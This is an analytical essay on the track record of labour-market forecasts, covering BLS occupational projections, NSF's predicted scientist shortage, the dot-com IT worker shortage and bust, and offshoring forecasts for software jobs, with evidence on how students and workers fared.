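Readers of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the careers guide that BLS bases on its projections, could reasonably take "much faster than average" as a good sign, but they could learn almost nothing from "about as fast as average". BLS expected 38 occupations to grow much faster than average between 1988 and 2000, and 25 of them did. It expected 101 to grow at about the average rate, but 20 of those declined and 22 grew much faster than average.

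### Missed turning points

BLS probably hurt students and workers most when it projected growth for occupations that then shrank. In the four rounds from 1960–75 to 1984–95, BLS got the direction wrong for 147 of the occupations that its economists could check, and 127 of those shrank after BLS had projected growth.

Secretaries are the largest example. BLS expected 385,000 more of them between 1988 and 2000, but 59,000 jobs disappeared as managers began to type their own documents. It projected that the number of travel agents would grow by 54% because it expected business travel and incomes to rise. Both did rise, but customers started booking online, and the number of agents fell by 6%.

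Other turning points come from outside the occupation. BLS projected 12.7% growth for aerospace engineers between 1988 and 2000, but aerospace manufacturing shrank by almost 4% a year and a third of the engineers' jobs disappeared. It projected that the number of petroleum engineers would fall by 14% between 1996 and 2006, but oil prices rose and the number grew by 30%. That recovery later drew too many students into the field. Hardly anyone can predict the economy and the spending decisions of the administration and Congress ten years ahead, but the demographer Vetter argued in *Supply and Demand for Scientists* that a correct forecast has to anticipate both.

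BLS does not try to predict large economic swings. This is defensible, because guessing in 1997 at a housing boom or a recession might have made most of its figures worse. But it means that its errors grow when students most need help. BLS projected half a million new construction jobs for 1996–2006, and the housing boom created two million. The year used to check the projection, 2006, was also close to the boom's peak, so even the actual figure was a poor guide for people starting careers in building.

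Old data made technological change harder to see. In the 1980s BLS surveyed each industry once every three years and took about 18 months to make the results available, so some figures were four and a half years old before its analysts began work. A student who then spent four years on a degree would graduate more than eight years after BLS collected those figures. Newer data would have helped only with changes that had already begun. Bishop and Carter point out that businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so past trends showed little of what the machines would do to clerical work.

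Analysts were also cautious. In the 1980s, people at BLS saw projecting a large change in staffing patterns as "going out on a limb". In the 1988–2000 round, BLS expected 39 of the 338 occupations checked to grow by 30% or more, but 107 did. It expected 67 to stagnate or decline, and 106 did. Rosenthal reports that BLS tried to correct for this caution, projecting declines for 125 occupations in the 1996–2006 round, up from 39 in the 1984–95 round. However, the share of occupations whose direction it got right did not rise.

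### The shortage of scientists that never came

While BLS was auditing itself, the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a much simpler forecast that did more damage. Peter House, a policy analyst at NSF, and his colleagues had studied the supply of scientists since 1985. Mervis reports in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that their work led NSF to warn of a cumulative shortage of about 675,000 college-educated scientists and engineers over two decades.

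The analysts knew that births had fallen in the 1960s and 1970s, so fewer Americans would turn 22 each year until the mid-1990s. They assumed that a constant share of 22-year-olds would earn degrees in science and engineering, and they called the resulting drop in degrees below the mid-1980s level a "shortfall". For example, using round numbers, if 5% of four million 22-year-olds earn such degrees, there are 200,000 graduates a year. If the age group shrinks to 3.2 million and the share stays the same, there are 160,000. Over 17 years, 40,000 fewer graduates a year adds up to 680,000.

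The shortfall was the gap between future and past supply. The calculation did not include how many scientists employers wanted to hire, so the shortfall would have been just as large if employers had stopped hiring scientists. It was therefore not evidence of a shortage in the economist's sense. NSF funds science education and research, so it stood to gain if Congress believed the number. In 1992 a House committee investigated the method and whether political considerations had influenced the prediction.

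Universities produced a more careful forecast, but it was also wrong. In *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989), William Bowen, a former president of Princeton, and Julie Ann Sosa estimated both supply and demand. They estimated retirements from the ages of current professors, then added assumptions about student numbers, class sizes and new PhDs. They predicted a serious shortage of university teachers from 1997, with only about seven candidates for every ten posts in the humanities and social sciences.

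The retirements were the easiest part to predict, because the professors were already employed. But universities did not have to replace each one with a permanent professor, and they gave more of the teaching to part-time and temporary staff. The number of new PhDs also rose, partly because of warnings like this one. Bowen and Sosa could not have known how universities would respond to tight budgets, but they could have given more weight to the possibility that universities would cut back on professors when they became expensive.

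BLS had used similar population figures to reach the opposite conclusion, projecting that the number of college teachers would fall in the 1980s because there would be fewer people aged 18 to 24. According to Rosenthal, the number rose because colleges recruited more older students and a larger share of young people enrolled. Population forecasts were useful in all three cases, but the forecasters went wrong when they assumed that people and institutions would behave as before.

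The warnings reached newspapers as well as specialists. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) reports that many people who entered graduate school at the time expected a welcoming job market and were "sorely disappointed". Its executive summary calls for future forecasts to include a process for evaluating them and correcting errors. BLS had been publishing audits of its own forecasts for years.

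## The dot-com boom and bust, 1995 to 2007

Five years after Congress investigated the National Science Foundation's predicted shortage of scientists, Americans began to hear about a shortage of computer workers. The internet was spreading quickly, and many companies were paying programmers to repair old software that could not handle dates after 1999. Investors bought shares in almost any internet company until prices peaked in March 2000 and then collapsed. Between 1997 and 2000, students had to judge whether the hiring would last until they graduated.

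### Counting empty posts

The main warning came in February 1997 from the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a trade association. It estimated that about 190,000 American jobs in information technology (IT) went unfilled in 1996 because employers could not find qualified workers, and it expected the problem to get worse. Officials at the White House and in three government departments took up the issue. In September 1997 the Department of Commerce published *America's New Deficit: The Shortage of Information Technology Workers*.

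Two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to check Commerce's reasoning. GAO concluded in *Information Technology* (1998) that Commerce had not shown that a shortage existed, but added that a badly supported claim can still be true.

ITAA's survey was one of the weak points. The association had approached 2,000 large and medium-sized companies and 271 had replied, a response rate of 14%. GAO considered 75% the usual minimum for drawing conclusions about a whole population. The low response rate matters because companies with many vacancies had more reason to reply. If the companies that replied had ten vacancies each on average and the rest had two, the true average would be about three, but the survey average would be ten.

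ITAA also gave too little detail about the vacancies for readers to tell how long they had been open, whether companies counted posts that contractors were already filling, or whether the pay was high enough to attract qualified people. Without knowing the pay, nobody could tell whether there was a shortage in the economist's sense or employers were offering less than the market wage.

A second ITAA survey, run with Virginia Polytechnic Institute and State University, estimated that there were 346,000 vacancies. Joyner's (1998) testimony to Congress for GAO, *Information Technology*, reported that 532 of 1,493 companies had completed a telephone interview. This 36% response rate was higher than the first survey's but still less than half of GAO's minimum. The new vacancy figure was 82% higher than the first, which looked like a rapidly worsening shortage. But the two surveys used different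 methods and had very different response rates, so the increase is not a reliable measure of one year's change.

A study group of the Computing Research Association (CRA) was less critical of ITAA in a 1999 report. It accepted that companies with serious hiring problems may have been more likely to reply to ITAA's survey, but noted that no statistically valid study had refuted the findings. Only 1.3% of IT workers were unemployed in 1997. The group admitted that this was weaker evidence than it looked, because highly educated workers usually have low unemployment and the IT rate had been between a third and half of the national rate since 1987. The national rate was also very low in 1997.

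### Comparing 95,000 jobs with 25,000 degrees

Commerce's second piece of evidence looked more solid because it came from official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had projected about 820,000 new jobs for programmers, systems analysts, and computer scientists and engineers between 1994 and 2005, plus 227,000 openings to replace people leaving these occupations. Together, these came to roughly 95,000 openings a year. American universities had awarded 24,553 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 1994, so the country seemed to be training only about a quarter of the people it needed.

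GAO accepted that demand was likely to grow, but objected to Commerce's supply figure. Commerce had left out master's degrees, retrained workers and 15,187 computing awards below bachelor's level, which it reported elsewhere in the same document. Its most important omission was graduates in other subjects. According to the National Science Foundation, only about 25% of people in computing jobs in 1993 had a degree in computing. The others had studied subjects such as business, mathematics, engineering and psychology.

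If a quarter of newcomers also had computing degrees, 24,553 computing graduates would imply about 98,000 newcomers a year, slightly more than the 95,000 that BLS expected employers to need. The two numbers Commerce presented as a gap were therefore just as consistent with no gap. This rough calculation doesn't prove that the market was in balance, because many people working in 1993 had started before computing degrees were common, and some computing graduates take other jobs.

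The degree figure was also out of date, because most of the 1994 graduates had started university around 1990, and it didn't show what students were choosing in 1997. Commerce stressed that degrees had fallen by more than 40% since 1986, but 1986 was the peak of an earlier boom, and the number had been fairly stable in the 1990s. Supply was already responding. CRA's study group reported that the number of new computer science majors at PhD-granting departments doubled over 1997 and 1998.

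BLS expected the number of systems analysts to grow by 92% and the number of computer scientists and engineers by 90%, but the number of programmers by only 12%. Programmers would account for about 64,000 of the 820,000 new jobs. A student who heard about the shortage and took a narrow programming course was therefore preparing for the slowest-growing of the three occupations.

### The argument about pay

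Blank and Stigler had tested claims of a shortage in the 1950s by looking at pay, and Commerce and GAO used the same test in 1998. Commerce cited surveys showing that pay for computer network staff had risen by 7.4% in a year, and that average pay for 11 of 26 IT positions had risen by more than 10%. GAO replied with BLS figures showing that from 1983 to 1997 weekly earnings in computer occupations had grown at about the same rate as in other professional occupations, or slightly more slowly.

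Both sides chose a period that suited their argument. An average over 14 years can hide a shortage that began 15 months before the study, and one good year doesn't show that a shortage will last. They also used different measures of pay. CRA's group suggested that private surveys showed larger rises partly because they included bonuses and stock options, while BLS counted only base salary. The group also reported anecdotal evidence of shortages in particular skills. A few years earlier, some new computer science graduates who knew how to build local area networks had received offers up to double their classmates' average. A college could have taught that skill in one course, whereas admitting more students to a four-year degree would have produced more network builders long after the gap had closed.

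ITAA dismissed these points, complaining in Nextgov's *IT lobbying group defends stance on worker shortage* that GAO "misses the bigger picture". It pointed to newspapers full of adverts for IT workers, websites listing thousands of assignments, and average starting salaries above $40,000 for new computer science graduates. This was reasonable evidence that companies were hiring, but it did not answer GAO's criticism. Adverts had been an unreliable guide in the 1950s too, and a high starting salary is a sign of shortage only if it rises relative to other graduates' pay.

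George Brown, one of the two members of Congress who had asked for the review, drew a different lesson: "a bad number can be more dangerous than no number at all."

The Commerce Department itself had hedged. Its report had "shortage" in the title, but the summary chapter called for more information about the IT labour market.

CRA's group warned that national shortages are very hard to predict, citing the National Science Foundation's failed forecast of 1990. It recognised that demand for Y2K repairs would end soon after 2000, but still expected demand for IT workers to grow rapidly for decades, even in a weak economy or when IT companies were in a downturn. This forecast was broadly right over a long period, since the computer services industry was much larger in 2006 than in 1996, but it was poor guidance for anyone due to graduate between 2001 and 2004.

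### When the students arrived

The enrolment figures below come mostly from CRA's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07*. CRA surveys departments that award PhDs, which produced about a quarter of US computer science bachelor's degrees in 2004. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the percentage changes CRA reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
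| 1994 | American universities award 24,553 computing degrees |
| 1997–98 | ITAA and Commerce warn of a shortage, and new majors at PhD-granting departments double |
| March 2000 | Technology share prices peak |
| Fall 2000 | PhD-granting departments have 15,958 new majors |
| March to November 2001 | The United States is in recession, and technology companies lay off staff |
| 2001–02 | Total enrolment at PhD-granting departments peaks at about 56,000 |
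| 2003–04 | PhD-granting departments award about 14,000 degrees, and the national total passes 57,000 |
| Fall 2005 | The share of all first-year students who plan to major in computer science is 70% lower than in fall 2000 |
| 2006–07 | PhD-granting departments award 8,021 degrees, and their enrolment is down to 28,675 |
| Fall 2007 | PhD-granting departments have 7,915 new majors |

The largest classes graduated about four years after share prices peaked and more than two years after the recession ended. Most of these students had chosen the subject while companies were still hiring. A first-year student in fall 2000 could have noticed that share prices had been falling for six months, but would have needed unusual foresight to predict the job market of 2004.

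New majors fell first, then total enrolment, then degrees, so universities were still producing more graduates each year while student interest was collapsing. Degrees began to fall only in 2004–05, when employers had already been dealing with the bust for three years. Many students then avoided computing, partly because they feared that companies would move the jobs abroad. Interest levelled off only in 2006, and new majors rose slightly in 2007.

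The dot-com episode fits the part of the cobweb model in which students respond strongly to the current market and graduate too late, but it fits the idea of a regular cycle much less well. CRA notes that computer science degrees had boomed before, nearly quadrupling between 1980 and 1986 to more than 42,000, then falling to around 25,000 for much of the 1990s. The 1986 and dot-com peaks were 18 years apart, while a simple cobweb with a four-year degree would put them eight years apart. New technologies and the wider economy probably set the timing of both booms, and the time it takes to earn a degree made the response late each time.

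### News from close to home

Students' responses to the dot-com crash depended partly on where they studied. Russell Weinstein's *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments* (2022) compared universities in areas that depended heavily on a troubled industry with universities elsewhere, using shocks that included the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. The number of students taking related degrees changed more at universities in the more exposed areas. That makes sense for students who intend to stay in the area, but many computing graduates move for work. A student near Silicon Valley and one in Ohio may apply for the same jobs but get very different impressions of the market while choosing a degree.

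Personal experience can also improve a student's choice. *How early career choices adjust to economic crises* (Grenet, Grönqvist and colleagues, 2025) examines Sweden's recession of the early 1990s, which hit manufacturing and construction hardest. Students whose fathers lost jobs in those industries were more likely to prepare for work in less-affected ones, and later had higher employment and earnings. The researchers concluded that many other students don't adjust because they lack information. But students near a failing industry can also overreact. The number of new computer science majors halved between 2000 and 2007, although the industry was larger at the end of the decade than at the start.

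### French workers who joined the boom

Students who graduated too late lost out, and so did many French workers who entered the industry while it was still booming. Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, report large long-term earnings losses for these workers. The detailed figures below are from an earlier version, Hombert and Matray (2019), *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*.

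Payroll records that French employers must file track a sample of private-sector workers from 1994 to 2015. Among skilled workers, meaning managers and professionals, who took their first full-time job by age 30, the information and communication technology (ICT) sector hired about 17% of those who started in 1996, 31% in 1999 and 19% in 2004. Hardly any older workers moved into the sector, so the boom drew almost entirely on people at the start of their careers.

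The comparison group was skilled workers who started in the same years in other sectors. Hombert and Matray estimated an equation of this form:

log w(i, t) = a(t) + β(t) × ICT(i) + c(t) × X(i) + error

Here w(i, t) is worker i's annual pay in year t, and ICT(i) is 1 if the worker's first job was in the ICT sector and 0 otherwise. X(i) stands for sex, age, year of entry and type of occupation at entry. β(t) is roughly the percentage pay gap between otherwise similar people who started inside and outside the sector.

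Workers who joined ICT between 1998 and 2001 started on 4.6% more than the comparison group. That advantage vanished soon after 2001. Their relative pay kept falling even after employment in the sector recovered, and by 2015 they earned 6.2% less. Over the whole period their total earnings, discounted at 5% a year, were 4.3% lower, a loss of about €18,400 in 2000 prices.

Hombert and Matray found that pay growth was 10.5% lower near the bottom of the distribution and 12.1% lower at the 75th percentile, with no sign that the boom had produced a few big winners and many losers. The loss was about as large for people who had started at fast-growing firms, and slightly larger for those at French subsidiaries of American companies. Adjusting for education, region and company profits made little difference.

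### Why their skills lost value

This pattern may have arisen because the boom attracted weaker workers, because the ICT sector paid badly after the bust, or because the workers' skills became outdated. To distinguish between these explanations, Hombert and Matray compared people who had started at different times.

| Year of first job | Pay gap at the start | Pay gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96, before the boom | About zero | 6.2% lower |
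| 1998–2001, during the boom | 4.6% higher | 6.2% lower |
| 2003–05, after the bust | 2.2% lower | About zero |

The first group chose ICT before anyone knew a boom was coming, so the boom could not have attracted them. They still had the same loss as the boom group, which counts against the idea that the boom brought in weaker workers. The third group worked in the same sector after the bust and caught up with other workers. If the sector had simply become a bad place to earn money, they should have fallen behind too.

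Layoffs do not explain the loss either. Hombert and Matray split pay growth into changes within a job and changes between jobs, and found that almost all of the relative decline happened within jobs. People from the boom years were also no less likely to be promoted, so there is no sign that crowding at the same career stage held them back.

Outdated skills are a more likely explanation for the earnings loss. The loss fell on people who had started in scientific and technical occupations, while managers who started in ICT did about as well as managers elsewhere. It was also larger for people whose first employer had a higher share of technical staff, but only inside the ICT sector. So the skills that lost value were probably technical ones from the boom itself, such as experience with tools that companies later replaced. Hombert and Matray do not argue that the boom made these skills obsolete.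 Rapid technological change may have caused both the boom and the loss of skills.

One weakness of the argument is that nobody measured the workers' skills, so obsolescence is inferred from who lost most. People who entered ICT after the bust may also have been unusually able or committed, since a falling industry puts off people with only a mild interest in it. Meng (2026), in *Sectoral Shocks and Gendered Responses in Higher Education*, models a similar effect among Swedish students after the dot-com collapse. In the model, more cautious students, who are more often women, avoid a field that has become risky, and those who still enter it are stronger on average. The later group may therefore have recovered partly because of who was in it. Workers who moved abroad also drop out of the French data, and some of the most successful engineers may have gone to the United States.

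In the 2026 version, Hombert and Matray add that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity. That money paid for the high salaries that attracted people to the sector, so anyone who chose a career based on those salaries was relying on a distorted signal.

The people in the French study found the jobs they had hoped for. A better forecast of the number of vacancies would not have helped them, because their loss came from the kind of skills they built after they were hired.

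### Graduating into the slump

Other workers graduated after the hiring had stopped. Studies of general recessions show that this can lower earnings for years. Lisa Kahn's *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010) followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered their starting wages by 6% to 7%, and wages were still about 2.5% lower fifteen years later. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) found a shorter effect among Canadian men. A typical recession cut their earnings by about 9% at first, but the loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten.

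The dot-com bust hit IT much harder than the rest of the economy. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) measures the effect on Swedish graduates with computing and electronics degrees. Swedish students usually choose their field before they start university, so few could switch when the market fell. Liu compared IT graduates with people from the same high school, university and graduating class who had similar school grades but a different degree.

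About 60% of IT graduates from the class of 2000 worked in the IT sector, but only about 20% of the class of 2003 did. The earnings advantage of an IT degree was 27 log points (about 24%) smaller for the bust classes than for the boom classes. This initial loss is much larger than the Canadian estimate for a general recession. Liu probably underestimates the loss, because he left out people with very low annual earnings, including some who were unemployed all year.

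Most of that loss was temporary, and after ten years the gap had narrowed to 6 log points. The graduates mostly recovered by moving into well-paid jobs outside IT, and they were still 15 percentage points less likely to work in the sector at that point. Experienced IT workers saw their earnings advantage fall by about 16 log points, and they mostly stayed in the industry but moved to firms that paid less. Liu (2025), in *Essays on the Economics of Specialized Skills*, also found steep early losses and a strong recovery outside IT.

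The two studies cover different people, which may explain why the French workers fell further behind over time while the Swedish graduates caught up. Liu followed people with IT degrees, wherever they worked, whereas Hombert and Matray followed people whose first job was in the ICT sector, whatever they had studied. A computing degree may hold its value better than experience with a particular set of tools, because graduates can use the general skills it teaches in other occupations. The Swedish graduates had to make that move early, while the French workers had less reason to leave until their skills had already lost value. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

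### Recruiting from abroad

Companies could also hire from abroad instead of waiting for students to graduate. The H-1B visa lets American employers bring in skilled workers for up to six years, and in 1998 Congress raised the annual limit from 65,000 to 115,000 for 1999 and 2000. A Computing Research Association study group estimated that IT workers had been getting 20,000 to 25,000 of the 65,000 visas a year. It expected H-1B holders to remain a small part of an IT workforce of about two million, perhaps less than 5%.

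But they were a large group compared with the number of newcomers. American universities had awarded 24,553 computing degrees in 1994, so foreign recruits on this one visa were arriving at about the same rate as computing graduates.

Congress raised the annual limit on H-1B visas again, to 195,000 for 2001 to 2003, just as the bust began. Employers used well under half of the limit in 2002 and 2003. Recruitment from abroad slowed within about a year of the downturn, but the number of new graduates kept rising until 2004.

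CRA's group had warned that bringing in too many foreign workers could damage the domestic supply. John Bound, Breno Braga, Joseph Golden and Gaurav Khanna tested that idea in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists in the United States* (2015). They built a model in which companies can hire new graduates, technical workers from other occupations, or foreigners. Easier recruitment from abroad keeps pay from rising as far in a boom, which makes computer science less attractive to American students. They fitted the model to American data, then simulated a market in which companies could never hire more foreigners than they could in 1994.

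In that simulation, computer scientists' pay in 2004 is 2.8% to 3.8% higher, and 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans work in the field. But the total number of computer scientists is 3.8% to 9.0% lower, because the extra Americans do not fully replace the missing foreign workers. Foreign recruitment therefore reduced pay and jobs for some American computer scientists and gave companies more staff. The direction of these effects is more certain than the exact percentages, which depend on assumptions about how far companies cut hiring when pay rises.

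## Forecasts of offshored computing jobs, 2002 to 2012

Computing graduates looking for work after the dot-com bust also began to hear that companies would move the jobs abroad. Economists call this offshoring, whether a company opens its own office in another country or hires a foreign supplier. In 2002 John McCarthy of Forrester, an American technology research firm, predicted that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. According to *Offshore Outsourcing* (Vaas, 2003), about 472,632 of these were computer-related, a more precise figure than a forecast twelve years ahead can support.

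Forrester updated the forecast in May 2004 and described its method. Its analysts took official counts of jobs in each occupation and rated how easily each kind of work could move offshore, using criteria such as how automated the work was and whether foreign workers had the skills. They drew a growth curve for each of four ratings. Their evidence on the pace of offshoring came from surveys of companies, four trips to India and briefings from suppliers, who stood to gain from predictions of growth.

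Forrester's forecast of the number of jobs offshored by 2015 depended only loosely on evidence of current offshoring. Forrester raised its estimate for the end of 2005 from 588,000 jobs to 830,000 because companies were moving work faster than it had expected. But it raised the 2015 figure only to 3.4 million, and attributed even that increase to newer job counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003, less than 1% of the jobs in the affected categories, so most of the 3.4 million came from assumed growth curves.

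The forecast was small compared with an American workforce of more than 140 million, but more serious for computing students. Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating* gives Forrester's 2004 figure for IT as 542,000 jobs by 2015, about 18% of the 2.9 million computer and mathematical jobs in BLS's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The two categories may not match exactly.

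### Jobs that could move and jobs that will

The Princeton economist Alan Blinder asked which jobs could move, whether or not companies would actually move them. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, sorted 817 occupations with up to three questions:

1. Does the worker need to be close to a specific place in the United States? If so, the job is highly non-offshorable.
2. If not, does the worker need to be close to the rest of the work unit? If not, the job is highly offshorable.
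3. If so, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? If it does, the job is non-offshorable. Otherwise it is offshorable.

He then gave each occupation a score from 0 to 100, using a government database of the tasks that workers in each occupation perform.

| Category | Occupations | Workers in 2004 | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 59 | 8.2 million | 76–100 | Programmers, data entry keyers |
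| Offshorable | 151 | 20.7 million | 51–75 | Software engineers, most factory workers |
| Non-offshorable | 74 | 8.8 million | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, sales managers |
| Highly non-offshorable | 533 | 92.6 million | 0–25 | Childcare workers, doctors |

Blinder's top two categories contain 28.9 million jobs, or 22% of the total, and the third brings this to 37.8 million, or 29%. Programmers scored 100, because they can send code over long distances with little or no loss of quality, and software engineers scored 74. The scores only rank occupations, and Blinder warned readers not to treat them as probabilities. He counted jobs that could move within a decade or two and expected companies to move only a fraction of them, just as the United States still had steelworkers after decades of offshoring.

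The scores were a matter of judgement, so Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate 799 occupations without seeing his ratings. The two agreed on whether a job could be offshored at all in 587 cases, or 73%. To account for chance agreement, Blinder calculated kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. He reported 0.79, but his formula gives 0.44 when applied to the numbers in his table. Another careful person could therefore have produced a noticeably different list.

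Mechanical methods had worse problems. The economist Lori Kletzer judged occupations by how concentrated they were in particular parts of the United States, a method that ranked lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to trade over a distance and data entry among the hardest. Blinder later pointed out that estimates of the share of American jobs that could move ranged from 11% to 38%. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Krueger (2009) surveyed households about individual jobs, and all their measures came out at roughly 25%. This gave economists a fairly stable estimate of how many jobs could move, but students needed a forecast of how many would.

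### The ACM task force

In 2004 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) set up a task force of computer scientists and social scientists to check fears about offshoring against the evidence. Its report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software* (Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, February 2006), cited BLS data showing that the United States had more IT jobs than at the height of the boom. The report estimated that offshoring eliminated 2% to 3% of IT jobs a year, which was small compared with the normal creation and loss of jobs. It treated a widely quoted figure of 12 to 14 million vulnerable American jobs as an upper limit, and warned that almost all estimates came from consulting firms.

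The ACM task force's estimated rate of job loss was no lower than the rate in Forrester's forecast, which had alarmed people. The task force's annual rate of 2% to 3%, on an IT workforce of two to three million, is 40,000 to 90,000 jobs a year. Forrester's figures for IT, 102,000 jobs moved by 2003 and 181,000 by the end of 2005, imply about 40,000 a year. The two groups disagreed mainly about job creation, which ACM expected to exceed the losses.

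ACM also had a stake in the answer because a computing society depends on students entering the field. The Computing Research Association's *ACM Job Study* (2006) reported concern that "misplaced pessimism" would put bright young people off computing. The advice to students was sensible whatever the forecast: get a strong grounding in the basics, keep skills up to date, and choose work that companies are less likely to automate or send abroad. The task force admitted that national supply and demand for software workers are hard to forecast.

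### What happened to software jobs

The table shows full-time employees, in thousands, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, using the *Employed full time* series for software developers and the matching series for programmers.

| Year | Software developers | Programmers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 707 | 689 | 1,396 |
| 2003 | 701 | 492 | 1,193 |
| 2005 | 778 | 524 | 1,302 |
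| 2007 | 872 | 485 | 1,357 |
| 2010 | 973 | 429 | 1,402 |
| 2015 | 1,287 | 450 | 1,737 |

ACM's reassurance covered IT as a whole, which includes support staff and network administrators. People who wrote software had less reason for comfort in early 2006, when employment in the two occupations together was still 7% below its 2000 level. It did not pass that level until 2008. The fear also matched what students could see at the time. In March 2004 the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reported that software-producing industries had lost 128,000 jobs, or 10%, since 2000.

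By 2015, however, the number of developers had grown by 82%, while the number of programmers had fallen by 35%. The decline in programmers is the best evidence for the offshoring forecasts, but many of the losses came early. Programmers lost 197,000 jobs between 2000 and 2003. Even if all 102,000 IT jobs that Forrester counted as moved by 2003 had been programming jobs, offshoring would explain only about half of that loss. The bust must account for much of the rest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Offshoring in the Service Sector* (2004) suggests two other causes of weak hiring in services generally: rapid productivity growth and the shedding of excess capacity in telecommunications.

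Some of the programmers probably just changed job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers, who reported 530,730 programmers in 2000. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* put the number at 320,100, and by May 2022 it had fallen to 132,740. The household survey found 422,000 programmers in 2022, so many people evidently call themselves programmers while their employers call them something else.

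### Testing Blinder's list

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship between them. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), which quotes a newspaper account of the study, reports that of 26 occupations Blinder had rated highly offshorable, 15 gained jobs, including actuaries, and 11 lost them, including data entry. Together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, while the occupations in the "offshorable" category gained more than 1.5 million.

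Ozimek found that people in high-scoring occupations were much more likely to work from home, and that the share doing so had grown fastest in those occupations. So Blinder had correctly identified jobs that people could do at a distance, but American companies often gave them to people working from home in the United States.

Ozimek's study has two weaknesses. He was chief economist at Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, so his employer gained from good news about remote work. And an occupation can grow at home while companies create jobs in it abroad, so his test can't show how many jobs moved or how fast the occupation would have grown without offshoring. That makes it impossible to tell whether Forrester's forecast was right. Blinder wrote in 2007 that nobody really knew how many jobs had already moved.

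The offshoring forecast sounded much too bleak, but the official forecast available to students in 2002 was much too optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing jobs, 2000-2010* projected that the number of applications software engineers would double and the number of systems software engineers would grow by 90%. The household survey shows that the number of software developers grew by 38% over that decade.

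### Fear of offshoring or fear of the bust?

Computer science enrolment was falling during this period, and commentators blamed both the bust and offshoring. Moshe Vardi, who co-chaired the ACM task force, recalled in Communications of the ACM that parents and students "became convinced the IT field had no future" and that enrolment, already hit by the crashes, "took another dive". Gray (2005), in *Brain Drain in The Tech World?*, named the slowdown as a major reason for the initial decline and offshoring as a later influence.

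In *Continued Drop in CS Bachelor's Degree Production and Enrollments* (2007), Jay Vegso, who worked on the Computing Research Association's enrolment figures, called the decline in degrees foreseeable from the downturn and slow job growth, and did not mention offshoring. A year later he told eWeek that the 2001 downturn had left "a lingering feeling that computer science wasn't a good field".

The timing supports Vegso, because the number of new majors fell every year from 2000, two years before Forrester's first forecast. Computing degrees had also fallen by a similar proportion after their 1986 peak, without any panic about jobs moving to India. The dot-com bust was therefore probably the main cause, and offshoring fears may have made the slump last longer.

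This evidence is weak. None of these writers asked a representative group of students why they had avoided computing, and fears about offshoring and the bust reached students at the same time, through the same news about layoffs. A better test would compare students who heard a lot about offshoring with similar students who heard little, in places where the bust had done equal damage.

### What a student put off in 2004 missed

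A student who started a computing degree in autumn 2004 would normally have graduated in 2008 or 2009. By then, far fewer people were graduating in the subject than in 2004, so there was less competition from other graduates. The number of software developers grew by 29% between 2004 and 2010, despite a recession and a 6% fall in 2009. By the end of the decade, the BLS careers handbook entry *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers* predicted "excellent job prospects" for software engineers.

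The same chapter predicted a 3% fall in the number of programmers by 2018, so the student's choice of course also mattered. Programmers' average pay rose 25%, from $60,970 in 2000 to $76,010 in 2011, while consumer prices rose about 30%. A student who avoided a narrow programming course lost little, but one who gave up a broad computer science degree probably missed a good career. The size of that loss depends on what the student studied instead.

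### How American visas filled Indian classrooms

Forrester's analysts asked whether foreign workers had the skills to do American jobs, which depended partly on US visa policy. Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, argue that H-1B visas led many Indians to study computing in the hope of moving to the United States. Most of them stayed in India, and Indian software companies hired them.

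Suppose a computing graduate earns 100 in India or 500 in the United States, and other graduates earn 120 in India. If the chance of a visa is 2%, a computing student can expect to earn 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 500 = 108, which is less than graduates in other subjects earn. If the chance rises to 10%, expected earnings rise to 140. More students then choose computing, but nine out of ten of them stay in India.

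To see whether students really behaved this way, Khanna and Morales gathered government examination records for 437 Indian colleges from 2000 to 2010. They used LinkedIn profiles to find out which courses had already sent many graduates to the United States, and estimated an equation of this form:

log(students) = β × links × log(visa limit) + controls

"Links" is the number of a course's past graduates in the United States relative to its enrolment, measured in standard deviations. The controls account for each college's own growth and local demand for each field. In the strictest version β is 0.121, which implies that when Congress let the limit fall from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, a course with links one standard deviation stronger than another's would have lost about 12% of its students relative to the other.

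The researchers found the same pattern using a different measure of American demand, the number of skilled-work visas issued to people from other countries. They also found that when emigration from an Indian region to the United States in an occupation rose by 1%, local employment in that occupation rose by 0.56%. Emigration should have reduced local employment if it hadn't also given people an incentive to train. These estimates compare courses and regions with each other, so they can't show how much of India's total expansion came from the visas.

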